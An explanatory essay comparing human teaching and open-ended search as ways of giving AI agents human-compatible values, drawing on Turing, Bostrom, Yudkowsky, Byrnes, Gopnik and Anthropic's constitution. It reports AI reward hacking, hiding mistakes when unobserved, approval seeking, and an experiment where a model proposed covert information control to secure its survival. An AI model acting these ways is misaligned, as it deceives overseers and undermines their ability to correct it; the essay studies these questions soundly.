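# Socially scaffolded learning and open-ended search as ways to produce aligned agents

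## Two ways of forming an agent

Socially scaffolded learning and open-ended search are two ways of producing an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue goals. In socially scaffolded learning, people guide the learner, demonstrate for it and correct it, and they withdraw their help as it becomes able. Open-ended search is an automated process that keeps generating new agents, tasks or designs without a fixed end point and builds on those it keeps. The process that forms an agent may shape the agent's values. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore want to know which process is more likely to produce human-compatible values, meaning dispositions to act in ways people would endorse on reflection, including when nobody is watching.

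Suppose a company trains two robots to tidy houses, each by a different method. The first spends a year with a family. The parents show it where the plates go, stop its arm when it reaches for a half-finished jigsaw, explain why, and check on it less as the months pass. For the second, engineers generate thousands of variants of the control program, run each in simulated houses, score the state of the floor after an hour, copy the best scorers with small random changes, and repeat. At the end, both robots clear a room equally well.

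Any difference in their values would show in situations that neither the parents nor the scoring program covered. Suppose a robot breaks a cup while the house is empty. It can leave the pieces where someone will find them or push them under the sofa. The engineers scored floors, so a variant that hid the pieces would have scored as well as one that swept them up, and better if hiding was faster. The parents would have objected if they had seen the robot hide the pieces. But a year of correction could also have taught it to hide breakages, since the parents never scolded it for those they didn't find, so knowing how each robot was made does not settle which one a buyer should trust.

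### Scaffolding

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in a 1976 article on how a tutor helps a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle. They meant help that lets a learner finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, describes how such help works. The tutor judges what the child can do now, gives roughly the support the child needs, watches the result and judges again. The tutor may narrow the choices, point to the feature of the task that matters, or demonstrate a more advanced solution. By Pea's definition, scaffolding must also fade. When the support is permanent, he credits the achievement to the person and the support together and calls it distributed intelligence.

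The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed a related idea, the zone of proximal development, which is the distance between the problems a child can solve alone and those the child can solve with guidance from an adult or help from more able peers. Two children who score the same on their own can have zones of different widths, and Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with help is more relevant to teaching than what the child can do alone.

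So far all of this concerns skill. Vygotsky's theory offers a way to extend it to values through internalization, which here means coming to act on a taught standard without the teacher's presence or reward. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes how this develops in children. Parents narrate what the child is doing, direct its attention and break tasks into parts. The child later talks itself through tasks, first aloud and eventually in silent inner speech, guiding and judging its own behaviour as a tutor would. Fading makes internalization visible from outside, because while the parents are in the room, nobody can tell whether the robot has taken on their standard or is only responding to them. Pea has a similar worry about pupils who learn science with educational software, and compares them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic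 but was following subtle cues from its owner.

Scaffolding also assumes that the learner has interests of its own and can get frustrated, which need not be true of an artificial learner. Sigaud and colleagues report that education researchers distinguish direct instruction, in which a tutor sets each goal, from free play and from guided play, in which the tutor steps into the child's own exploration to make it more fruitful. Scaffolding belongs with guided play. Much of the tutor's work is to motivate the child by drawing it towards the tutor's goal and away from others, keeping it on course, and containing its frustration.

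### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine the way we teach a child is about as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated that sixty people might be able to program an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience not called education. He hoped the initial state would be simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

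Turing did not expect to get the child program right at the first attempt, though, so this founding proposal for raising a machine also included a search for better child programs. The experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will fix it.

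Turing also thought that reward and punishment could be at best a part of teaching, because the amount of information that reaches a pupil through them cannot exceed their number. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can single out one possibility among about a million (2 to the power 20), which is fewer than the number of ways to order ten words. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders. The family uses such a channel when it explains about the jigsaw, whereas the tournament, as described, has only the score.

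In the same pages, Turing also describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. An agent can satisfy a teacher without sharing the teacher's standards. Approval seeking means acting to obtain a good judgment, regardless of what that judgment was meant to measure, and a teacher may have trouble detecting it. Turing expected teachers to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the machine, even if they could predict some of its behaviour.

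### Open-ended search

Eiben and Smith set out the steps of an evolutionary search in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. A designer first chooses a way to encode candidates (for a robot, this might be a list of the connection strengths in its controller) and a measure of fitness, a score for how good a candidate is. The program then makes new candidates by changing some values at random or by combining values from two or more parents. It scores each candidate and keeps some as parents for the next round, favouring the fitter ones, so small improvements accumulate. Eiben and Smith report that in experiments with evolved robots, behaviour was uncoordinated at first but became efficient under a wide range of conditions within a few hundred generations.

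With robots, there is an extra step between encoding and score. The encoding fixes the body and controller, these produce behaviour in some environment, and the fitness measure scores that behaviour. Two controllers that behave alike during scoring therefore get the same fitness, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere, as in the broken cup example.

Many such searches pursue one stated target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search and contrast it with open-ended search, where the designer sets up conditions that might produce complex and varied results. The search can use an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts connection strengths to improve a score.

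Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition that depends on an observer. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of things and tries to predict later ones. Write e(t, v) for the expected error when an observer who stopped watching at time t predicts what the system produces at a later time v. Two conditions then have to hold:

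- Novelty: for any times t < u there is a still later time v such that e(t, v) > e(t, u). An observer who stops learning will eventually meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: for any times t < u < v, e(u, v) < e(t, v). An observer who has watched for longer predicts better.

A television that switches between unrelated channels may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

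Neither condition requires competition. Competitive selection, in which the candidates that outperform others are kept and copied and the rest are discarded, is one way to drive an open-ended search. Another is to reward novelty, keeping a candidate because it does something earlier candidates did not, even if it performs poorly. So a worry about ruthless winners does not automatically apply to a search for novelty, and the creativity of open-ended search is not in itself a reason to use tournaments. The tidying tournament is competitive but hardly open-ended, because the houses and the score never change. To become open-ended, it would have to keep inventing new houses and chores, or new kinds of robot. It also matters whether people choose which systems to copy or whether that depends on which systems survive in an open environment.

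### How language models combine the two

Reward is a signal of how well a learner has just done, and reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward changes a learner during its lifetime, whereas fitness determines which candidates leave copies. Both are stand-ins for something people want, and both are open to reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. They also distinguish three meanings of "goal" that are often confused: what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm actually rewards, and what the finished agent pursues. Alignment can fail because the algorithm rewards something other than what the designer hopes for, or because the agent pursues something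 other than what is rewarded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several kinds of training for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and many current AI agents. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of human-written text. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise those that don't. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward, which suits mathematics and computer code because a program can test the answer. When the check looks only at the result, this is task-only training, which rewards completing the task and ignores how the model completed it. According to the report, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly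 from post-training, the stages after pre-training, and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

Neither route describes this process well. Pre-training exposes a model to more human culture than any child meets, but there is no tutor who judges what the model can already do and adjusts the help. Human feedback comes closer to teaching. Yet the people who give it often just compare finished answers, which is the narrow channel Turing complained of, and nothing in the procedure clearly corresponds to fading. Automatically graded training looks more like the tournament, since the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens the successful ones, although the competitors are attempts by one network and not separate agents. Around all of it, developers alternate training with tests until the model meets their specifications, much as Turing's experimenter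 would. (The same report uses "scaffolding" for the software that connects a model to tools and memory, a sense unrelated to teaching.)

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws an optimistic conclusion from the human share of this mixture. It argues that value systems are too complex and implicit for anyone to write down, that language models have picked up people's implicit values from text, and that human feedback strengthens an existing tendency to give satisfactory replies. If that is right, a model learns much of what an upbringing provides before anyone sets out to teach it. The argument applies less clearly to a model that has since been trained for a long time on automatically graded tasks.

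Open-ended search can also draw on human influence. Designers of open-ended systems have long struggled to steer them towards results that people find meaningful. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, point out that recent systems use language models to generate and evaluate candidates because these models have absorbed human preferences from their data. Such a search therefore judges its candidates with a model trained on human writing. Sheth and colleagues place existing systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, so most real agents can't be cleanly classified as raised or evolved, and it is more useful to ask which process produced each disposition.

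### Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as possible solutions to what he called the value-loading problem, which is how to cause an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists evolutionary selection among the candidate methods. The rationale is that evolution has already produced creatures with humanly desirable values. The summary also lists associative value accretion, in which a machine would acquire values as people seem to, by starting with machinery that forms new values in response to experience.

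Bostrom had doubts about each, which another set of notes on the book, *From: Superintelligence*, records. A powerful search may well find something that meets the formal criteria and violates the expectations nobody wrote down, and the process might create and mistreat minds along the way. With value accretion, the human machinery may be too complex to reproduce, and an approximate copy could generalise differently from a person and arrive at goals nobody intended. So his doubt about search falls on the criterion, and his doubt about upbringing falls on the endowment, meaning whatever a learner has before the upbringing begins: its learning rule, drives, reward function or earlier training. (He also discussed "motivational scaffolding", which is giving a machine interim goals and replacing them later. It does not require a teacher.)

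*Superintelligence 20* quotes a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had overstated the difficulty. Davis argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need a good understanding of their morality, and that it was then hard to see what would stop its makers from getting it to follow that morality. Language models have since made his claim about understanding look right, but the second claim is less certain, because a robot can know what the family would think about the hidden cup and still hide it.

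### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Four things can be mistaken for an effect of the route. One is endowment, or what the agent starts with. If the family's robot starts from a pre-trained language model and the tournament starts from random connection strengths, the robot may own up to the cup because of what it learned from text, and the year of teaching may have added little.

The source of feedback can differ too. The caregiver, which supplies the learner's social feedback, can be a person or a program, and so can the judge in a search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could make the selections in an open-ended search, or that a learned model of human preferences could guide it. Comparing learning from a family with a search that uses an automatic floor score therefore changes both the method and the source of feedback.

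Another confound is what the feedback rewards. The engineers could have deducted points for hidden breakages, and the parents could have praised only a clean floor. If the family's robot turns out gentle because the family rewarded gentleness, the lesson is to reward gentleness, whichever way the robot is trained. The last confound is later training. A robot tested right after its upbringing may behave differently from one tested after months of task-only training simply because the two are at different stages of development.

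A cleaner experiment would start with two groups of copies of one robot and have the same people use the same account of good conduct for both. They would give one group demonstrations, explanations and help that fades. For the other group, they would only choose which variants to copy. Both groups would then go through the same task-only training, with the broken cup and the empty house as tests before and after it. Any remaining gap between the groups would be evidence about the effects of explanation, adjustment to the learner, fading help, and the continuous history of a single pupil.

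Advocates of either route could still object that such a design removes their route's main advantage. Search's strength is that it tries far more candidates than any person could watch, and Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on human input can make it too resource-intensive to be practical. Teaching instead gives a few learners a great deal of attention each. Which route a comparison favours might therefore depend on whether it gives both equal hours of human attention or equal computing power.

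## The case for raising agents through human teaching

The argument for teaching an agent its values has four premises:

1. Human values are too varied, and depend too much on the situation, for anyone to write them down in full.
2. People acquire many of their values from other people, without needing a written version.
3. A machine that can learn from people could acquire values in the same way.
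4. Values that a learner acquires along with its abilities are harder to separate from those abilities later.

If these premises are all true, people should start teaching an agent values as soon as it starts learning anything. Someone who doubted only the last premise would still want human teaching, but could leave it until the agent was already capable. Developers have mostly trained language models this way, with pre-training first and human feedback afterwards.

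### Why rules are not enough

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini asks how a robot surgeon could apply it to a pianist with gangrene in her dominant hand. The pianist will die unless the surgeon amputates. She swears she doesn't want to live if she can't play, but she has a fever and may not mean it. The law can't guide the surgeon, because the dispute is over which outcome is the harm. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues more broadly that values differ so much between cultures and ideologies that there is no unique set for a machine to align with.

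Developers can have a program learn values from what people do instead of writing the values down. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, traces how alignment methods moved towards this approach. At first, designers wrote the reward by hand, and programs found loopholes. One soccer-playing program earned a fraction of a goal each time it took possession of the ball, so it learned to vibrate beside the ball and take possession many times per second. Later programs observed a person and inferred the reward the person seemed to be pursuing. After that, developers began to train programs with human feedback. Christian thinks these steps brought the relationship between person and machine closer to care, though he sees large gaps. For instance, a program that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour will help him gamble.

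Neither a list of rules nor a record of behaviour captures what people would endorse on reflection. This somewhat supports teaching, but it doesn't rule out search, since search can also use human judges.

### Gopnik on care

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children. Caregivers pass on the discoveries, goals and values of earlier generations, but they also give children a protected place to experiment and come up with their own goals. Children need this freedom because human environments change from one generation to the next. If they copied their parents exactly, they would end up with norms suited to a world that no longer existed.

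Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, contrasts care in this sense with the social contract, in which independent agents trade so that each gets more of what it wants. A parent's interests instead expand to include those of an infant who can't yet make decisions, and a good parent helps the child towards goals that may conflict with the parent's own. Care succeeds when the child can decide for itself. The family with the tidying robot would be caring for it in this way if they explained why the jigsaw mattered, and later listened when the robot suggested keeping jigsaws on a tray.

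The freedom to revise is the difficult part for alignment. Rini accepts it almost without limit and compares intelligent machines to teenagers. She would let them reach moral decisions that no human finds acceptable, provided they can give reasons that people find intelligible, and would have people intervene only to prevent obvious and immediate harm. A developer who adopted that policy would sometimes give up on human-compatible values, because people can understand a machine's reasons and still reject them after reflection. Gopnik makes the milder claim that the changing goals of successive generations have by and large served the human community so far. But that record comes entirely from human learners, who are born with social drives that a machine may lack.

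Raising agents through human teaching would also make them less predictable. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview from October 2025, Gopnik argued that caregiving increases the variation among children, citing her own family, in which six siblings grew up in the same home and turned out completely different. Parents may like that variation, but a developer who needs to know how the next model will behave probably won't. Gopnik was not proposing care as a way to train chatbots, since in the same interview she described generative AI as a cultural technology, like print or a library, through which people get information from other people. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that models were already proving theorems, and her account of caregiving does seem to fit a system better the more it acts on its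 own.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) builds on Gopnik and Christian to argue that people generate values rather than finding them ready to encode. They do so by tending to what matters to them, putting it into words and committing themselves to it. If Rousse is right, no list of values could be complete, and a learner would have to take part in the practices that produce them. But Rousse points out that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. A devoted teacher could therefore pass on bad values.

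### Model raising

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply the idea of an upbringing to language models. They object to adding values after pre-training, because users can get around the additions so easily. They would redesign the training text itself, with five changes:

- First-person perspective: a single persistent "I" perceives everything in the text. The model doesn't get the bare text of *Moby Dick*. It gets an account by someone who is reading *Moby Dick* today.
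- Lived experience: facts arrive as part of an episode. The narrator reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data, for example, and sees how one lie required more lies.
- Social interaction: the narrator takes part in scripted conversations as a student, a peer or a member of a family.
- Ordered data: the text moves from simple to complex. Definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
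- Early commitment to values: the text reflects the chosen values from the first token, meaning the first word or piece of a word that the model sees.

An ordinary pre-trained model learns from many authors and can imitate any of them, so a user with the right prompt can make it imitate a nasty one. Aydin and colleagues hope that if a model learns every fact and skill through one character, it will tend to default to that character and will have trouble using its knowledge against the character's values. They trained no model to test this conjecture, and only experiments can show whether early values survive later training.

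One sample of their proposed text shows how much depends on how the text is written. A grandfather tells the narrator, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you," and the narrator replies that this makes sense. The grandfather is appealing to self-interest. A model that absorbed the lesson literally would have a reason to be kind when someone could return the kindness, but no reason to admit breaking a cup when nobody else was home. Gopnik contrasts this kind of bargain with care. A better script could fix the problem, but someone would first have to notice it in a body of text that Aydin and colleagues measure in terabytes or petabytes.

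No group of people could write that much, so Aydin and colleagues suggest having existing language models rewrite existing text. These teacher models would have the same shallow values that the method is supposed to improve on. Aydin and colleagues answer that such models misbehave mostly when malicious users manipulate them, and no such users would be involved in the rewriting. This addresses manipulation but not flaws that appear without it. Minai cites a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that large language models develop coherent value systems under current alignment methods, and that some value themselves over humans. A student model might absorb those values as deeply as it absorbed the kindness.

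A model raised through human teaching would also be harder to adapt to commercial products with different goals. Aydin and colleagues reply that flexibility gives a product little advantage if a clever prompt can make it serve a rival's purposes.

### Teaching in stages

Minai also wants training to include ethics from the beginning. He compares current practice to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and thinks it is worse because the model already has vast knowledge. He would train agents in stages of growing perceptual, cognitive and behavioural complexity, and at each stage teach values that the agent can already act on. Those values would continue to limit its choices as its abilities grew. His examples are a child who learns to avoid tantrums and a puppy that is house-trained before it has more options. Under this plan, the tidying robot would learn to leave people's things alone while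 it could only push objects across the floor, before it had a working hand.

Minai gives no experimental evidence that values learned at an early stage persist. Even if they don't, developing an agent in stages has a practical advantage, because a weak agent's mistakes do less damage and its teachers have time to correct them. This approach would be hard to apply to language models as developers now build them, since pre-training gives a model many abilities at once.

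*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) proposes giving agents a upbringing closer to a literal childhood. The agents would have bodies, start with some innate competences, develop others by acting in the world and learn the rest from people. The paper describes a toddler who sees his father, arms full of presents, at a closet door and runs over to open it. To do the same, a robot would have to infer the father's goal, see that his plan was about to fail and offer to help.

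When Stefik and Price wrote, developmental AIs had not surpassed the abilities of infants. They still lacked skills in nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing. These are serious gaps for a theory of moral teaching, because people learn socially through these channels. Stefik and Price also hope that the approach would make training more democratic, presumably because a person can teach by showing and talking without owning a data centre. Language models, by contrast, are fluent but have had no childhood, and model raising amounts to writing one for them.

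### How far laboratories have moved

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has adopted part of this programme. Its January 2026 post *Claude’s new constitution* explains why it replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. Anthropic thinks a model must understand why people want it to behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations.

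*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a bare rule can go wrong. If trainers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person, Claude might generalise that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Askell and colleagues still keep a few firm rules for high-stakes cases, because rules are more predictable and make it harder for users to manipulate the model.

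Claude does much of the teaching, using the constitution to write conversations in which the document might be relevant, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can train later models on the results. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the document before Anthropic published it. The text was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, so the model must have learned it in training. Reciting the document is weak evidence that the model has internalized it, since a child can recite a catechism without believing it. Anthropic itself warns of a gap between how it intends its models to behave and how they actually behave.

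Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand their reasoning and ideally agree with it, which resembles how caregivers treat a child in Gopnik's account. They also want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own moral reasoning, because imperfect training could have given it harmful values or mistaken views. Rini objects to this kind of control and thinks people should persuade such machines rather than reprogram them. Anthropic's position seems easier to defend while nobody can reliably check a model's values from outside, and parents keep a veto over young children's choices for a similar reason.

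Another study of character training, which targets a model's dispositions more than its skill at tasks, is a small experiment in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (Endo, 2025). A language model answered moral dilemmas, rated its answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, and then rewrote them as if it had reached a higher stage. Endo trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to prefer the rewritten answers, and the trained model's responses reached stage six. However, the training and the test used the same scale, and a language model scored the responses, with developmental psychologists checking the results.

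Endo also prompted both versions to put their own survival first. The original model proposed covert control of information. The trained one promised to build cooperative relationships so that people would see its existence as "natural and indispensable". That is a better answer, but the plan still served the model's own survival.

### Live teaching and written teaching

Most of these lessons have no human teacher present. A live teacher responds to what the learner does, but in text that depicts teaching, an author has written both sides of the lesson in advance. The narrator who agrees with the grandfather will never misunderstand him in the particular way this model does, so the grandfather never corrects that misunderstanding. Aydin and colleagues' ordering of the data is also fixed and doesn't adjust to the model, although they call it "scaffolded".

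Children also evaluate their teachers. In Human Centered's *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, a conversation with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, Gopnik said that children are sensitive to whether a teacher is knowledgeable and trustworthy, and whether the lesson connects with what they already know. A learner that can ask questions and watch what the teacher does has more ways to judge these things.

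Some methods have some, but not all, features of human teaching. When people compare a model's answers, they respond to what that model did, but they usually give only a preference. Claude can also rank a model's own answers, and the constitution supplies reasons, but the judge is then a program.

Live teaching can also go badly wrong. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Within hours it was praising photos of Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down. Rini takes this as a warning about letting the internet play with a developing mind. Developers can check written lessons before the model sees them, but nobody could check Tay's conversations in advance.

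### Parents fail too

Loving parents sometimes raise liars and bullies, so a good upbringing doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Minai accepts this and sets a lower target, which he calls bounded alignment. The agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. He expects no more of an advanced agent than of well-behaved humans and trained animals, and he concedes that even deeply embedded values may fail under stress or toxic influences.

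This is a fair reply to critics who compare upbringing with perfection, but it is less reassuring about very capable systems. Societies survive bad upbringings partly because one person can do limited harm and others can restrain them. Copies of one badly raised model would share its flaws, and Minai expects advanced agents to be able to out-think humans. The human standard may be good enough for a robot that tidies houses, but it is too low for a system that nobody could stop. Copying could also help, because a developer could raise several agents and copy only the one that turned out best. The developer would then be combining teaching with selection, as Turing's experimenter did.

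Some parental failures look just like reward hacking. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding the boy water. The soccer program had exploited its reward in the same way, but Christian notes that parents use incentives as a short-term tactic that serves broader aims. A parent who discovers the problem can stop paying and explain why. An agent that receives only a score gets no such explanation, which is the limit Turing saw in teaching by reward alone.

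### The cost of a teacher

Chiang estimates that making a person takes several hundred thousand hours of effort. An eighteen-year childhood contains only about 158,000 hours, including nights, so he must be counting the work of several people. At twenty dollars an hour, 300,000 hours would cost six million dollars. That is more than any family would pay for an agent to clean its floors, but a company could pay it once and copy the trained agent.

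Chiang pointed out that a developer who changed the design of an agent raised through human teaching might have to wait years to find out whether the change had helped, because each new version would have to grow up in human company. Gopnik agreed, and thought that more intelligent creatures would take longer to judge. A baby chimpanzee is more competent than a human baby, for example, so an early test would pick the chimpanzee. An automated search could run through a great many generations while one such agent grew up.

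Developers can train agents with a small amount of human feedback. Christian describes a 2017 experiment in which a person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices over about an hour, the robot could do backflips. Language model developers extend this with a reward model, a program that learns to predict people's preferences and then scores many answers that no person has read. But while people can recognize a backflip in a clip, they can't tell from two clips which robot would admit to breaking a cup while it was alone.

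Model raising and Anthropic's synthetic data save even more hours of human work, because a language model writes the lessons or ranks the answers. In most of those hours, a person would have watched one learner and adjusted the teaching to it.

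## The case that teaching fails without built-in social drives

Plans for raising an agent assume that it will respond to teaching roughly as a child does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, attacked that assumption in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a science fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, remove the lever that controls this ability, and use it to make their own ship do the same. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving home make the same mistake of copying the lever without the machinery it controls. In his analogy, kind parents are the lever, and the machinery is what a child's brain inherits that turns kind treatment into a kind adult.

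### The detached lever argument

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that an upbringing affects only a creature that can respond to it, so sending a lizard to college would not civilise it. People forget this about children because nearly all children have the necessary machinery. Upbringing is the visible difference between one child and the next, so people give it the credit.

He also thinks the machinery must be complicated, based on an argument from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a sensor for cold and a connection from it to the coat. Similarly, a disposition to become kind if one's parents are kind takes more machinery than plain kindness.

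Children's built-in machinery also transforms what it receives. Children who grow up hearing an incomplete mix of languages end up speaking a creole, a new language with a full grammar. Children return kindness for kindness, but they also test limits, and some become spoiled if the kindness looks unconditional. Natural selection produced these responses in creatures that lived in tribes. A machine has no such history, so Yudkowsky expects it to respond in these ways only if its makers arrange for it to. An AI that only wanted to maximise the number of paperclips would still want that after being raised by loving parents.

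The comparison with fur is weaker than it looks, though. A conditional response is more complex than an unconditional one when the response is fixed, as a coat is, but learning can be the simpler design when there is a lot to acquire. For example, a child who inherits the ability to learn any language doesn't have to inherit the vocabulary of each one. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't program unconditional niceness certainly can't program niceness that depends on good parents. That doesn't follow if niceness has too much content to write down, which is why people proposed teaching it. He does accept that some information has to come from the environment.

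The essay also dates from a time when people expected to write an AI's responses by hand. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write the code that makes a neglected AI resent them. Developers of language models instead train a network on human text, and the network learns patterns of response that nobody programmed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* They point out that neither a baby nor an AI starts as a blank slate. Some children learn to be cruel and others learn to be kind, but human brains are predisposed towards both, and an AI with a different architecture and origin may not be predisposed towards either. In a footnote, they respond to the point about human text by observing that an AI that imitates a drunk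 person doesn't become drunk.

They cite ChatGPT, which seems to lead mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis, as a sign that trained models have ended up with different values from ours. The example could have another explanation, since people with ordinary social instincts also tell vulnerable people what they want to hear. Having a human brain also guarantees less about a person's values than the argument might suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* observes that most parents teach much the same lessons, yet one child grows up to think all property is theft and another to think that people should bomb abortion clinics. Those two at least have the same kind of brain, and nobody knows how similarly an AI would generalise.

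### Byrnes's two systems

Yudkowsky says little about what the machinery is, but Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to describe it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, runs on logic that the genes specify. It supplies the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem, making pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on for dozens of other drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses the division, explains that the learning part can learn almost anything and the steering part determines what it is trained to learn.

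A simple reward can produce complicated preferences. The chess program AlphaZero gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and from this develops elaborate judgments about which positions are good. If its makers swapped the signs, the same program would come to prefer losing positions. Similarly, in Byrnes's account, a family supplies much of a child's experience, but the child's steering system determines which parts of it are rewarding.

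It is hard to see how genes could reward anything as abstract as respect. People form the concept of an insult during their lives, as one of a vast number of unlabelled patterns in the cortex, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern it will be. Yet an insult has to trigger an inherited reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His proposed answer combines innate visual detectors in the midbrain, learned associations in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and adjust the rate of learning. The theory is, as he says, a sketch. Part of it relies on groups of neurons that mark other people as friends or enemies, and he acknowledges in the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025) that, as far as he knows, nobody has found them yet.

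### Approval Reward

Two drives in Byrnes's theory matter most for alignment. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that the friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend's feelings are about that person, so being liked is pleasant and being blamed is painful. Both drives reverse towards enemies, which produces spite and an urge to pick fights. Byrnes thinks engineers should leave the reversed versions out of an AI.

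Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but it also works in the imagination. Someone who does something a friend would admire can get a faint reward by picturing the friend finding out. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and that the feeling it produces is pride. The reward also depends on whose approval it is, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

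In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes compares Approval Reward with an ordinary reward. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want to be "noticed following the rules", with a deceptive streak underneath, rather than to take pride in following them. Because the button depends on what the engineer sees, a tidying robot trained with it would lose nothing by pushing the broken cup under the sofa in an empty house. Approval Reward depends on what the learner is thinking, so a robot with that drive would be penalized as soon as it pictured the parents finding the pieces.

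Byrnes thinks Approval Reward gives people at least a small push towards keeping a norm even when they are sure that nobody will find out, because the situation resembles others in which they got caught. Knowing they are safe doesn't remove the reaction at once, just as a person sitting on a box with a giant spider inside stays anxious even if they know the box is sealed. But the push may be very small. The same drive also makes people lie to avoid blame, flatter the powerful and drop friends who disapprove of them. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel this drive weakly or not at all. If he is right, a person can grow up among kind people, learn what they expect and still not care about it.

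The drive may also make a pupil willing to change. An agent normally has a reason to keep its goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if they change. Byrnes argues that people are more relaxed about changes in their values because what they want to want depends largely on what their friends and idols would admire. Without a similar drive, a capable pupil might resist any lesson that threatened its goals, and correction would work only while the teacher could enforce it.

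### Why a loving family is not enough

Byrnes therefore thinks that good values require both suitable social drives and suitable experience. A loving family provides only the experience, so it is not enough for an agent that lacks the drives. He adds that an agent that keeps learning after it leaves home will tend to settle into whatever its own rewards favour in the wider world, much as grown children drift from their parents' habits.

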